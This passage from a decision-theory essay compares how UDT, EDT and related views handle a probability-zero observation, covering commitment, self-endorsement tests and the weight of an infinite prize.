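In a compromise discussed in the post, the agent follows UDT but eventually updates on each thing it learns. In Gretel's case or at q, this agent would have to condition on a null event, so it would need the conditional probabilities that UDT doesn't require.

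### What would decide the case at q

Judging procedures by average results favours declining in Case A if the agent uses the zero convention. With probability 1, an agent that would decline is a dollar richer than one that would take the prize. Repeating the throw does not change this, because the probability that q ever appears is zero even in an endless series. An observer would therefore almost certainly see decliners ahead, but would see no case where an agent could have taken the prize.

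Meacham's theory gives the same advice as UDT here. Oesterheld's principle, applied after the reading, favours taking the prize, since the dollar is no longer possible. If we extend Arntzenius and colleagues' view of binding to EDT, an EDT agent should commit to declining if it can do so before the throw, and otherwise it can rationally take the prize at q. The view that an agent's decisions should serve a shared purpose permits either answer, depending on whether the agent values a dollar in throws that did not happen.

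One possible test that doesn't already assume one of the theories is whether an agent using a theory would choose to keep using it for future decisions. Under the zero convention, EDT fails this test before the throw in Case A, because an EDT agent would pay up to a dollar to bind itself to decline. UDT passes if the agent trusts its prior, but *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* notes that there is no known proof that a UDT agent would avoid rewriting itself, and says that one with a broad prior probably would rewrite itself.

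The test also depends on the weight of the infinite prize. If q has infinitesimal probability and k is greater than 1, an EDT agent would prefer before the throw to take the prize, and would still take it at q. Case A then gives no reason to evaluate policies rather than acts. If k is less than 1, the agent's earlier plan and its choice at q conflict again. Resolving that conflict would require saying what k is and whether an agent that has seen q should still care about the dollar.
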